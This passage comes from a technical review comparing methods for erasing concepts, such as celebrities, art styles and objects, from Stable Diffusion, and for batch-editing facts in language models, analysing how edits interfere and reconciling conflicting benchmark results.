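| Shared anchor | s² (β_iᵀa)(α_iᵀα_j)(β_jᵀa) |
| Overlap between edits | (β_iᵀx⊥)(α_iᵀα_j)(β_jᵀx⊥) |
| Cross term | 2s (β_iᵀa)(α_iᵀα_j)(β_jᵀx⊥) |

The anchor part can build up quickly because every edit in the sequence uses the same a. Any prompt that has something in common with "person" picks up a contribution from every celebrity the provider has erased.

Two conditions remove all the terms that couple different edits. If β_iᵀa = 0 for every edit, the anchor part and the cross term vanish. If α_iᵀα_j = 0 for every two different edits, what remains of the overlap part is

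Σ (β_iᵀx⊥)² ‖α_i‖²

over all edits except the intended one. This still grows in proportion to the number of edits. Suppose each of 100 edits moves an unrelated prompt's output by 1% of some length. If all the shifts point the same way, they add up to 100% of that length. If they are at right angles, the total is only 10%, because the squares add up instead of the lengths.

#### The two constraints

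The paper's method, CEASE, starts from SPEED's solver and imposes the two conditions as far as it can. The anchor invariance constraint adds the anchor's embedding to those that SPEED already holds exactly fixed, so D_ia = 0. The historical orthogonality constraint adds up all past updates, uses a singular value decomposition to find the main output directions of the total, and removes those directions from the new update. This constraint applies only when past edits substantially affect the new target. Using the total avoids storing every past direction, but it misses directions that cancel in the sum.

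The first constraint also satisfies one of the two conditions for matching the joint solve. If no edit changes the anchor's output, the edited weights still map the anchor to W0a, so the wanted output stays the same from one edit to the next. CEASE doesn't meet the other condition, because it never adds erased embeddings to the retention matrix.

Requiring orthogonal outputs can substitute for that missing condition, but it weakens some edits. In the example above, suppose Clinton and Cruise both need the change r. Clinton's edit moves Cruise by 55% of r. The remaining 45% points along the direction that Clinton's edit used, so the orthogonality constraint would block it and leave Cruise at 55%. The recursive solution gives both men 94% of r. It lets edits share an output direction and prevents interference on the input side by choosing each β to respond little to the other targets. Real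 edits lose less than this under CEASE because the changes needed for different people are not exactly parallel.

The decomposition has two other limits. It compares only lengths, so if later edits turned Clinton's intended change r into −r, the measured error would be zero. It also treats the size of each update as given, but with a drifting anchor, earlier edits make the later α_i grow, and the error can then increase faster than the square of the number of edits.

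### One hundred celebrities in sequence

The test of CEASE erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another, with "person" as the anchor for each, and checked another 100 whom the edits should preserve. Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, named the person in each image. FID compares the edited model's images for 1,000 everyday captions with the unedited model's images for the same captions.

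| | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| SPEED with orthogonality only | 1.5% | 63.7% | 59.7 |
| SPEED with a fixed anchor only | 3.5% | 65.2% | 48.6 |
| CEASE (both constraints) | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

UCE's erased accuracy of zero is not evidence of successful erasure, because the model had collapsed and produced noise for everyone. SPEED still produced recognisable images of most of the retained people the model could generate before the edit, but it badly damaged images of everyday scenes. For erased people such as Tom Cruise, it produced noise instead of the intended ordinary portrait.

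Keeping the anchor fixed accounts for most of CEASE's advantage. This change alone cuts SPEED's FID by more than half, and adding the orthogonality constraint then improves FID by only 2.4 and retained accuracy by 0.7 points. This is consistent with anchor drift causing most of the damage. Fixing the anchor is also easy to adopt, because it adds only one column to a constraint that SPEED already has.

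CEASE's erased accuracy was low after 100 edits, so old erasures rarely came undone, even though the solver doesn't protect them directly. The shared anchor probably helped, because when all targets move to the same place, a later edit tends to push earlier targets further towards it instead of back. Each of the paper's three tasks uses a single anchor for all its targets ("person", "art" or "object"), so they don't cover the harder case in which targets need opposing changes.

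The other two tasks show a similar pattern. After erasing 100 art styles, SPEED had an FID of 188.8 on everyday captions and CEASE had 50.3. The paper describes this as a 73% reduction relative to the strongest prior method, but SPEED was far from the strongest on that measure. Sculpting Memory, a fine-tuning method for sequential requests, scored 42.5, better than CEASE, although it changed the retained styles much more. After erasing 100 objects and characters, CEASE had higher retained accuracy than SPEED (71.0% compared with 66.2%) but left more of the erased ones recognisable (11.8% compared with 5.7%).

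An exact recursion would give the same weights whatever the order of the requests. CEASE doesn't guarantee this, but its FID on everyday captions varied little with order, averaging 46.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7 over five random orders of the 100 celebrities. The paper doesn't report this test for the other methods.

#### A different result on Stable Diffusion 2.1

The ranking changes on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder with 1,024-dimensional embeddings.

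| | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.8% | 75.6% | 0 |
| UCE | 47.0% | 68.2% | 48.5 |
| SPEED | 12.2% | 72.0% | 41.9 |
| CEASE | 34.2% | 69.6% | 38.2 |

SPEED beats CEASE on both accuracies here, and CEASE leaves a third of the images of erased people recognisable. UCE doesn't collapse, even though it solves for the same 100 people in sequence with a fixed retained list. The paper attributes the collapses to the sequential setting and not to the particular model, but this table is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Sequential editing seems to make a collapse possible but not inevitable. One possible reason UCE didn't collapse is that every method erased more weakly on this model, so the updates, and the errors they passed on, may have been smaller.

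#### Is the order of solving to blame?

The paper doesn't run one solver both ways on the same concepts, which would be the cleanest test. The nearest comparison is with SPEED's joint test, in which Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one solve and measured an FID of 44.97 on everyday captions. The sequential FID was 107.2, more than twice as high. Retained accuracy in the joint test was 95% of the unedited model's, compared with 77% for SPEED in sequence and 93% for CEASE.

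The two protocols recognise faces differently, though. Li and colleagues used the GIPHY detector and the sequential test used a general vision-language model, so only the relative accuracies can be compared, and only roughly. The sequential test also set SPEED's cutoff for small singular values at 0.1, while Li and colleagues use 0.0001 when erasing many celebrities. The higher cutoff lets each edit disturb the retained concepts more, and 100 edits in a row would repeat that disturbance, so the cutoff could explain some of SPEED's damage.

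If the comparison holds up, CEASE brings sequential editing back to about the level of the joint solve (FID 46.2 versus 44.97). The exact recursion might do the same without an orthogonality constraint. The sequential test kept the retained list fixed and switched off SPEED's filter, so with a fixed projection the recursion would have applied directly.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* didn't test a method that adds erased embeddings to the retention matrix while holding the wanted outputs at their original values. Its closed-form baselines, UCE, SPEED and RECE, were each solved afresh on the current weights, and the others were fine-tuning methods. The results therefore show that CEASE improves on sequential editing without these precautions, but not that a provider that keeps the 768 by 768 matrix needs CEASE's constraints.

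## How far do real models meet the conditions for joint edits?

Whether edits to many concepts can be solved together depends on how much the concepts' embeddings overlap. Most measurements of that overlap come from language models in which researchers edit many facts at once. Editing facts differs from erasing concepts, but both involve a linear system of the same form.

Such large batches began with MEMIT (Meng et al., 2022). The columns of C are the vectors that enter a feed-forward layer at the last token of each subject. To compute each column of R, MEMIT uses gradient steps to find a change to the output that makes the model produce the new fact. Only the last step, which solves for all the facts at once, is closed-form. Redirecting a concept to an anchor needs no such search, because the anchor's original output determines R.

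### Facts about different subjects

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured cosines between these input vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The cosines averaged 0.04 for different subjects and between 0.88 and 0.92 for different phrasings of one fact. Dai and colleagues use the same property to argue that changes meant for other subjects have a negligible effect on each fact, so interference comes almost entirely from facts about the same subject.

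Even when targets are nearly orthogonal, small overlaps can add up if an editor sums separate edits. Random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of ±1/√d. If n edits of equal size are summed, the other edits typically shift each target by an extra √((n − 1)/d) times its required change. For 100 unrelated targets in Stable Diffusion's 768 dimensions, that is 36%. Consistent overlap is worse. If 1,000 targets all have a cosine of 0.04 with each other and need the same change r, the summed edits would move each target by about 41r. The joint solution gives every target exactly r, with an update at most 2% larger than it could be for orthogonal targets.

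Interference between facts about the same subject also can't explain every failure. Dai and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into six models, using CounterFact, a dataset in which every fact has a different subject. The table compares MEMIT with their own method, EAMET, which chooses similar required changes for similar inputs. The vector lengths come from the models' published configurations.

| Model | Entries in the input vector | Success, MEMIT | Success, EAMET |
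|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 11,008 | 25.0% | 89.1% |
| Deepseek-7B | 11,008 | 62.1% | 89.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13,824 | 48.0% | 92.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 14,336 | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 18,176 | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 90.1% | 90.5% |

MEMIT did worst in the models whose input vectors have the fewest dimensions. This is consistent with the dimension count, since 10,000 independent targets leave only 1,008 dimensions for everything else in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 8,944 in Qwen2.5-7B. The six models differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. EAMET's results show that 10,000 facts can fit even in the smaller models if their required changes are chosen to agree.

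Misalignment between inputs and required changes doesn't predict failure by itself. MEMIT's edits worked far better on Qwen2.5-7B than on LLaMA2-7B, even though its total misalignment score was higher on Qwen (18,498 versus 11,506). Misalignment may do little harm when there is spare capacity.

Dai and colleagues have better evidence from a single batch. They edited 200 facts in LLaMA2-7B and then put five extra tokens in front of each prompt, which lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 84.2%. Accuracy was 94% among the ten facts with the lowest misalignment and 46% among the ten with the highest. The groups are small, but the batch size is the same for both. Their theorem adds less support. It bounds the error on each fact by a sum that includes the fact's own share times the length of its required change, so the bound is at least as large as the whole change even when the fact receives its full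 change and nothing else, which makes the error zero.

### Facts about the same subject

Suppose m facts have exactly the same input vector, and ρ is the strength of each edit relative to the retention term, as before. Each fact then receives the share

ρ/(1 + mρ)

of its own required change and the same share of every other fact's. At ρ = 10, a fact edited alone gets 91% of its change. One of five facts gets 20% of its own and 78% from the other four. If all five need the same change, the shares add up to 98% of it. In a test by Dai and colleagues on 10,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, MEMIT's success fell as the number of facts per subject rose, while EAMET's stayed stable.

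MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for a single change to the output that makes the model produce all the new facts about a subject. Identical inputs then require the same change, so an exact solution exists.

Liu and colleagues found that such a solution is much more fragile. They added random noise of a given length to the output vector found by the search and checked whether the model still gave the new answers to the original prompts. The tolerance radius is the greatest noise length at which accuracy stays above a threshold such as 90%. In a test with 200 samples, it averaged 92.9 for facts edited in isolation and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. The radius describes the output that the search chose, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the linear solve. An erasure's tolerance could be quite different, because the model already produced the anchor's output before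 the edit.

The smaller margin becomes a problem when someone asks about the fact in other words. Rewording the prompt shifts the input vector, and the edit turns this into a shift of the output, which averaged 26.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits fail on questions and instructions because this shift is greater than the average radius of 23.3. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The radius describes random noise, while rewording shifts the output in a particular direction, to which the model may be more or less sensitive. The averages also don't show for how many individual facts the shift exceeds the radius.

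They attribute the smaller radius to the gradients for different facts being nearly at right angles. That can't be the whole explanation, because when two gradients are at right angles, a small step that helps one fact leaves the other unchanged. If the gradients were opposed, each step would undo the other.

Their other explanation is that MEMIT's retention term penalises changes along directions that are common in general text, so the edit relies more on rare directions. Suppose the retention matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and two phrasings of a fact have the vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), whose cosine similarity is 0.92. An exact edit for the first phrasing under a uniform penalty gives the second 92% of the change. With this retention matrix, the second phrasing gets −60%, because the edit relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the two vectors have opposite signs.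 Replacing MEMIT's retention matrix with the identity lowered the average output shift from 26.1 to 17.4, though some of that drop could come from a weaker edit overall.

Liu and colleagues argue that the original matrix is redundant because different subjects hardly overlap. That argument is less convincing for erasure, where the concepts to keep are often close to the target. TIME, which uses a uniform penalty of this kind, damaged many neighbouring prompts.

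### The same facts in two languages

In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tested additivity directly. They built a set of 1,010 facts rooted in Chinese culture, with English counterparts, and used MEMIT to write up to 1,000 of them into Llama3-8B in Chinese, in English, or in both languages at once. They then compared the weight changes at one layer.

The cosine between the Chinese and English updates, with each matrix treated as one long vector, was between 0.027 and 0.042. This alone is weak evidence about the inputs, because the cosine between two rank-one updates is the product of the cosine between their output directions and the cosine between their input directions. Two cosines of 0.2, for example, would give 0.04.

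Better evidence is that the sum of the two updates nearly reproduced the update from the mixed batch, with a cosine above 0.976 and a difference always less than 23% of the mixed update's length. Hu and colleagues call this additivity almost perfect, which is too strong for an error of up to 23%. The result also shows only that the updates for the two groups of facts nearly add, not that the updates for individual facts within each group do. If the inputs for the two languages are orthogonal in the inner product weighted by the retention matrix, the two group solutions sum to the joint solution even when the facts within each group interfere strongly.

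The success rates are consistent with this for large batches but not for small ones. With 1,000 facts, adding the English edits left success on Chinese prompts at 63.2%. With ten facts, adding them raised it from 73.0% to 94.2%, which independent edits wouldn't do.

Edits that don't interfere across languages also don't carry over well between them. After 1,000 edits in Chinese only, success was 63.2% on Chinese prompts and 19.6% on English ones. If a text encoder separates languages in the same way, erasing "Bill Clinton" would not erase his name in Chinese characters, which an editor would have to add as another target. The study covers two languages and analyses the weights of one layer in one model, so other language pairs could behave differently.

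### Protecting several domains at once

With a null-space constraint, the question becomes how many directions remain free once the editor protects everything on the list. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, studied this for edits in several domains, including general facts, Chinese-language knowledge, safety and sentiment. Each domain's reference inputs have their own null space, and an edit that protects two domains can use only the directions that lie in both. Their Conflict Index measures the loss:

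1 − (dimensions in both null spaces) / (dimensions in the smaller one)

If two domains leave 8 and 6 dimensions free and share 3 of them, the index is 0.5, because half of the smaller null space is lost. Liang and colleagues average the index over the edited layers. Their highest value was 0.431, so the worst pair lost about 43% of the smaller null space on average. Adding more domains can reduce the shared space further.

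The index depends on the amount of reference data as well as the domains. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 reference inputs per domain, and report that the ranking of pairs stayed broadly the same with 50. But 50 inputs can rule out at most 50 of the 14,336 dimensions in Llama3-8B, so the index would be below 0.01 for every pair. The 43% is therefore specific to their reference sets.

By the same count, space can be tight in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If a list of painters and a list of celebrities each leave 600 of the 768 dimensions free, at least 432 remain free when the editor protects both lists. If each leaves 400 free, the guaranteed minimum is 32.

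When domains conflict, MuEdit orders the edits to avoid putting conflicting domains next to each other, and drops some of the weaker directions from the protected set. Changing the order alone raised AlphaEdit's final success on ZsRE from 30.1% to 55.1%. The space shared by all the domains doesn't depend on the order, and a joint solve has no order, so this gain reflects how the sequential method handles the constraints.

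Dropping directions loses some protection, as SPEED's cutoff also does. For the worst pair, Liang and colleagues had to cut the rank of one protected set by 38.2% to bring the conflict below their threshold. In a separate test on single domains, performance changed little with cuts of up to 30% and got clearly worse beyond 45%.

### Models with many experts

A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and adds up their weighted outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. The output for a fact therefore depends on several weight matrices, and a joint solve has to include them all. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the closed-form solution in *MoEEdit* but consider it too computationally demanding, because its matrix has a row for every input entry of every expert. They update one expert at a time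 instead.

The size is less of an obstacle when the batch is small, because the earlier rearrangement that turned CCᵀ into a Gram matrix gives the same solution using a matrix with only one row per edit, or 1,000 by 1,000 for 1,000 facts. A harder problem is that an edit can change which experts the later layers select. Gu and colleagues limit this by projecting each expert's update onto the null space of that expert's retained inputs.

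### Text embeddings in image generators

Joint erasure depends on the overlap between concept embeddings in an image generator, which none of these figures measures. The language-model figures are a poor substitute because they describe activations inside feed-forward layers with more than 10,000 entries, while the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 receive 768-entry vectors from a text encoder.

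The evidence from images is indirect. In the AGE experiments mentioned earlier, erasing a concept mainly damaged its close neighbours in a graph of concepts, as we would expect if unrelated embeddings overlap little. But AGE changes the model by gradient training, so the pattern also reflects every step between the text and the finished image. Damage too small to notice after one erasure could also add up across a hundred erasures.

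Overlap probably varies with the kind of concept. In tests by Moon and colleagues, erasing a painter with UCE damaged other styles far more than erasing a celebrity damaged images of other people. Painters' names may overlap more than celebrities' names, although the choice of anchors also affects the damage.

An editor can measure the overlap by running the target names through the text encoder and computing the Gram matrix of the vectors that the edited layer receives. Tian and colleagues instead measured the average similarity of their text segments with a separate embedding model, so their figures describe similarity of meaning and can't predict the size of an edit. If the editor also protects a retained list, the matrix should use the projected targets.

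The average cosine between targets isn't enough to judge the result. If all targets have pairwise cosines of 0.5 because they share one component, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is 0.5, and the joint update is at most 41% larger than for orthogonal targets. But 101 targets of length one with pairwise cosines of −0.01 are almost orthogonal in pairs, and yet their embeddings add up to zero. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero, and no linear edit can give all 101 the same nonzero change.

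## How do closed-form edits compare with iterative erasure?

Fine-tuning doesn't require the target embeddings to meet any linear condition. The fine-tuning methods that appear most often in comparisons are ESD and Concept Ablation, both from 2023.

### How fine-tuning erases a concept

At every denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in an unfinished image x. Write ε(x, c) for the original model's prediction with prompt c, and ε(x) for its prediction with the empty prompt. The difference between them is the effect of the prompt on the image. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which reverses this effect. It trains the edited model's prediction ε′(x, c) to match

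ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets how hard to push away from the concept. Suppose that at one point in the image the original model predicts 5 without a prompt and 7 with "Bill Clinton". At η = 1, the edited model should predict 3.

In each training step, the edited model draws part of an image from the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original model makes both predictions for that image, and a gradient step moves the edited model's prediction towards the value above. ESD needs no training pictures. It also has no anchor, so it doesn't specify what the model should draw instead, which may be why Lu and colleagues found fewer faces after ESD erased celebrities. The objective has no term for retained concepts either. The ESD-X version trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-U trains the other layers.

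Concept Ablation does use an anchor. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described it in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The original model generates pictures of the anchor, the training procedure adds noise to them, and the edited model learns to minimise

‖ε′(x, c) − ε(x, a)‖²

averaged over those noisy pictures x, where a is the anchor's prompt. If the original model predicts 5.5 for "a person", the edited model should predict 5.5 for "Bill Clinton". This is UCE's erasure term, ‖Wc − W0a‖², moved from the output of one matrix to the output of the network.

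Fine-tuning has an advantage over closed-form edits because its error includes everything that the linear equations leave out, such as the softmax and the words around the name. But the network's output isn't linear in its weights, so fine-tuning has no counterpart to the condition DC0 = 0. It can protect Bill Murray only by penalizing changes on sample prompts, with no guarantee that the protection extends to other prompts.

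### One concept at a time

Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing ten object types and five painters' styles, one at a time. They scored the objects with ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the styles with CLIP. The table gives the averages. The drop in accuracy on the other objects or styles is in percentage points.

| | Erased accuracy, objects | Drop on other objects | Erased accuracy, styles | Drop on other styles |
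|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.9% | – | 79.5% | – |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 | 21.0% | 8.8 |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 | 17.2% | 6.7 |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 | 14.5% | 1.1 |
| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 0.5 |

ESD damaged the other objects more than UCE did in all ten cases. At least some of this difference is due to ESD's objective, which has no retention term, rather than to gradient training. AGE also trains by gradients, but it searches for an anchor that limits side effects, and it preserved the other objects better than UCE in six of the ten cases. The null-space constraint in Double Projections preserved them better than AGE in all ten.

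UCE's average of 7.8% for erased objects is also misleading, because the golf balls and cassette players discussed earlier account for most of it. The average for the other eight objects is 1.3%, compared with 5.7% for ESD on the same eight. UCE fails badly on only a few objects here, and an editor could find them by checking each target.

ESD and AGE produce a different model on each run. ESD's accuracy on erased garbage trucks, for example, was 20.5% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. UCE and Double Projections always return the same weights, so Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for them. The two methods' scores still have some sampling error because the test images start from random noise.

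Sun and colleagues ran a similar test with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They erased one class at a time and used CLIP to classify the images. These are their results, averaged over all ten classes:

| | Erased accuracy | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.3% | 98.6% |
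| ESD | 18.2% | 86.8% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 97.4% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 98.4% |
| SPEED | 12.8% | 98.4% |
| OCE | 2.7% | 98.6% |

Concept Ablation erased almost nothing, so its perfect retention is not evidence that it works well. Sun and colleagues ran every competing method with the default settings from its official code, which may stop too early for these classes. Closed-form edits also failed on some classes. SPEED removed nearly all the cats but left 58% of airplanes and 38% of birds recognisable.

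Li and colleagues measured how much images in the styles of four other painters changed after Van Gogh was erased. The mean FID was 104 for ESD-X, 71 for Concept Ablation, 44 for UCE and 29 for SPEED. SPEED also removed more of Van Gogh than ESD-X did (CLIP scores of 26.29 and 27.04, where lower means more was removed), so weaker erasure doesn't explain its lower FID. But FID overstates the harm. With ESD-X, the other painters' CLIP scores fell by only 0.35 to 1.48 points, so the images changed a great deal but still mostly matched their prompts.

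All three comparisons come from groups that developed a competing method, and each group's own method looks best in its comparison. Their results for ESD and UCE are more trustworthy, because none of the groups developed either one. All three found that ESD damaged related concepts more than UCE did. The difference is less clear for everyday scenes. In another test by Sun and colleagues, the FID on everyday captions after erasing Van Gogh was 13.60 with ESD and 14.53 with UCE.

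### One hundred celebrities at once

The joint test is harder. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while trying to keep another 100. Sun and colleagues later repeated the test with the same two lists, five prompt templates and face detector. The first three columns of numbers come from the SPEED paper and the last three from the OCE paper.

| | Erased (SPEED paper) | Retained | Seconds | Erased (OCE paper) | Retained | Seconds |
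|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.18% | 89.66% | – | 99.17% | 97.51% | – |
| Concept Ablation | 42.86% | 58.82% | 9,000 | 0.80% | 11.13% | 5,400 |
| ESD | – | – | – | 18.84% | 24.16% | 1,800 |
| MACE | 4.80% | 80.20% | 1,736 | 8.02% | 91.60% | 1,800 |
| UCE | 0.00% | 20.92% | 2.1 | 58.67% | 76.79% | 2.1 |
| RECE | 2.43% | 23.71% | 11.0 | 0.00% | 21.78% | 25.0 |
| SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 5.0 | 5.21% | 92.67% | 5.0 |
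| OCE | – | – | – | 3.44% | 94.42% | 4.3 |

Plain fine-tuning does badly in both tests. ESD kept only a quarter of the people it was supposed to keep, and the share had already fallen to 35% after erasing ten. MACE, which combines training with closed-form edits, is the only competitive alternative to the newer closed-form methods.

Sun and colleagues have no stake in whether SPEED or MACE does better, so their half of the table is the better evidence for comparing the two. In their results, SPEED does better on both accuracies, but its lead in retention is about five images out of 500 per group. In the SPEED paper, that lead is about 27 images, and MACE erases slightly more. SPEED therefore does at least as well as MACE, and possibly better.

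OCE's lead over SPEED deserves more caution because Sun and colleagues chose a different erasure weight for OCE at each list length (1,500 for ten celebrities, 1,200 for fifty and 900 for a hundred) but kept the default settings for the rival methods. Li and colleagues likewise changed SPEED's cutoff for the larger test.

### Why the two tests disagree about UCE

The SPEED and OCE papers report opposite failures for UCE when it erases a hundred celebrities. In the SPEED paper, UCE erases all of them and most of the people it should keep, for a combined score of 34.60 out of 100. In the OCE paper, it leaves more than half of the erased celebrities recognisable and scores 53.74. With ten targets, the papers roughly agree, reporting accuracy on the erased celebrities of 0.20% and 2.45% respectively. With fifty and a hundred targets, that accuracy stays at zero in the SPEED paper but rises to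 38.90% and 58.67% in the OCE paper.

The two groups must have tested different weights for UCE with 100 targets, because a difference in scoring can't explain the gap between their results. The CLIP score on everyday captions doesn't involve the face detector, and the papers agree on it for the unedited model (26.53 and 26.56). For UCE with 100 targets, it is 13.49 in one paper, where the model had stopped drawing everyday scenes, and 25.23 in the other, where it still drew them well. The unedited model's accuracies do differ by eight or nine points between the papers, perhaps because of the sampler. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of DPM-Solver, and Sun and colleagues don't specify theirs.

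The anchors also differ, with Li and colleagues using "person" and Sun and colleagues using "celebrity". An anchor closer to the targets makes the required changes smaller, which could reduce the damage to retained people. But the choice of anchor doesn't explain the failed erasure. In UCE's formula, the shares of the required changes that reach each target don't depend on the anchor, so a complete edit would have turned Tom Cruise into a generic celebrity instead of leaving him recognisable.

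A heavier weight on retention would explain the difference better, because it would weaken erasure, protect the other people and keep everyday scenes intact. RECE's results support this explanation. RECE starts from a UCE edit and then erases more, and it collapsed in both papers, with everyday CLIP scores of 12.09 and 12.93. In the OCE paper, RECE behaves much like UCE in the SPEED paper, but UCE itself behaves differently. This would make sense if RECE's code kept the old weights for its UCE step and the standalone UCE code had changed.

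Both groups say they used the default settings from UCE's official code, but those defaults may have differed. Sun and colleagues follow that code in choosing which FLUX layers to edit, and FLUX is newer than the UCE paper, so the code has changed since its first release. Neither group reports the version or the weights it used. A difference in weights is the most likely cause, but confirming that would take a rerun.

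The results for Concept Ablation also conflict, and changing a single retention setting would not reconcile them. In the SPEED paper, the model with 100 erased celebrities could no longer draw everyday scenes (a CLIP score of 14.93), but its images of retained people were often recognisable. In the OCE paper, the model still drew everyday scenes well (25.59) but had lost nearly all the celebrities. The training times suggest that the schedules differed. The SPEED paper reports 90 seconds per celebrity at every list length, while the OCE paper reports 120 seconds with ten celebrities and 54 with a hundred. The number of training steps can determine whether a fine-tuned model erases too little or too much, so a comparison that doesn't tune it may not be a good test of the method.

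SPEED's results, by contrast, are stable across the two papers. It kept 95% of the unedited model's retained accuracy in both.

### Running time

Closed-form methods are much faster than iterative ones, and their advantage grows with the number of targets. When Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities instead of 10, SPEED's time rose from 3.8 to 5.0 seconds, or about 0.013 seconds for each extra person. MACE needed about 17 seconds per extra person and Concept Ablation 90. In a closed-form edit, an extra target only adds a term to the sums, and the matrices to be inverted or decomposed stay the same size. Fine-tuning has to run the whole network forwards and backwards many more times for each extra target.

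Li and colleagues report that SPEED is 350 times faster than MACE. Sun and colleagues object that SPEED's time of 5.0 seconds leaves out the steps that prepare its retained list, and Li and colleagues don't specify what that time includes. But even if the preparation took a minute, SPEED would still be 27 times faster than MACE.

It matters more for the comparison between SPEED and OCE. OCE's 4.3 seconds also leave out the 3 seconds of preparation needed to average the caption tokens. Sun and colleagues' times for UCE and SPEED match those in the SPEED paper to the decimal at all three list lengths, while their times for MACE and RECE don't. They probably copied the matching figures instead of measuring them on their own A100, in which case OCE's 4.3 seconds and SPEED's 5.0 seconds may come from different machines.

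Fine-tuning can be fast. Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method, took 53 seconds for all 100 target celebrities in the test by Sun and colleagues, but 51% of them were still recognisable afterwards, and only 49% of the celebrities it was meant to leave alone were.

The benefit of faster edits depends on how often an editor has to edit and test. To evaluate one 100-celebrity edit as Li and colleagues did, an editor must generate 1,000 celebrity images and 1,000 images from everyday captions. At one second per image, that takes 33 minutes, longer than MACE takes to make the edit. An editor who tests every edit this thoroughly would finish only about twice as fast with SPEED as with MACE. The gain is greater for someone who applies a tested procedure to frequent removal requests, or who lacks the hardware for training. Zhang and colleagues ran their closed-form edits in a few seconds on an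 Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card.

### Methods that combine training and formulas

For each target, MACE trains a small module, a low-rank change D_i to the cross-attention weights. It generates a few images of the target, marks the region where the target appears, and trains the module to reduce the attention from that region to the target's name. Training produces one module per celebrity, and MACE then needs a single weight change that erases all of the celebrities.

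Adding the modules up would cause the leaks described earlier for summed single edits. MACE uses least squares instead. Let the columns of E_i be the embeddings of prompts about target i. The merged change D should act on them as module i does, and have little effect on the retained concepts, so MACE minimises

Σ‖DE_i − D_iE_i‖² + ‖DC0‖²

with a weight on the second term. Setting the slope to zero, with K0 for the weighted retention matrix, gives

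D = (Σ D_iE_iE_iᵀ)(Σ E_iE_iᵀ + K0)⁻¹

MACE merges its modules using UCE's joint solution, except that the required changes, D_iE_i, come from training instead of an anchor. The conditions for compatible edits therefore apply to MACE as well. If two targets have nearly the same embedding but their modules need different changes, the merged weights have to be a compromise between them.

Li and colleagues' comparison with SPM suggests that the merging matters. Like MACE, SPM trains a small module for each concept, but it adds the modules together, normally scaling each one by how closely the prompt resembles its target. With ten celebrities erased, SPM kept 5% of the others recognisable without this scaling and 52% with it, while MACE kept 88%. With fifty erased, neither version of SPM produced a single recognisable celebrity. The two methods also train their modules differently, so the merging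 may not account for the whole gap.

RECE repeats the closed-form solve. After a UCE edit, it looks for an embedding that still gets the target's old output from the edited weights. This search is another least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. RECE adds the embedding to the targets and edits again, repeating the process for a few rounds. It needs no gradient training, so with a fixed number of rounds it is still closed-form in the sense used here. The extra rounds erase more. When Snoopy was erased, its CLIP score ended almost 5 points lower than with UCE. But each new target takes up more of the space that retained concepts use, and the FID for the other four characters was 2 to 5 points higher than with UCE.

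SPACE, the method in Novello and Tonello's *EMPTY SPACE*, repeatedly computes a closed-form solution because one formula can't both fit the required outputs and determine which weights to set to zero.

### Fine-tuned erasures interfere too

Edits can also interfere with each other in iterative fine-tuning, because erasing one name changes weights that other names use. CeFlune, another iterative method, had a mean erasure rate of 96.2% for single concepts and 83.9% when it erased five together.

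Li and colleagues also included training-based methods in their test of erasing up to three cartoon characters. The table adds the results for these methods to the earlier figures for Pikachu.

| | Pikachu's FID, one target | Pikachu's FID, three targets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 16.81 | 21.40 | 4.59 |
| UCE | 19.06 | 29.20 | 10.14 |
| SPM | 19.82 | 37.51 | 17.69 |
| Concept Ablation | 26.14 | 46.47 | 20.33 |
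| MACE | 65.71 | 110.12 | 44.41 |

All the methods that use training did worse than the two closed-form ones, but some did more serious damage than others. After Concept Ablation erased three characters, Pikachu's CLIP score was 27.36, almost the same as in the unedited model (27.44), so the images still showed Pikachu. With MACE it was 19.76, within the range of the scores for the three characters that MACE was supposed to erase (19.35 to 20.12), so MACE had in effect erased Pikachu as well.

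This is hard to reconcile with MACE's good results on celebrities. The difference may arise because MACE needs a retention weight suited to the number and kind of targets. Li and colleagues had to choose that weight themselves when they erased fifty celebrities, because the official code had no setting for a list that long.

### Prompts that don't name the concept

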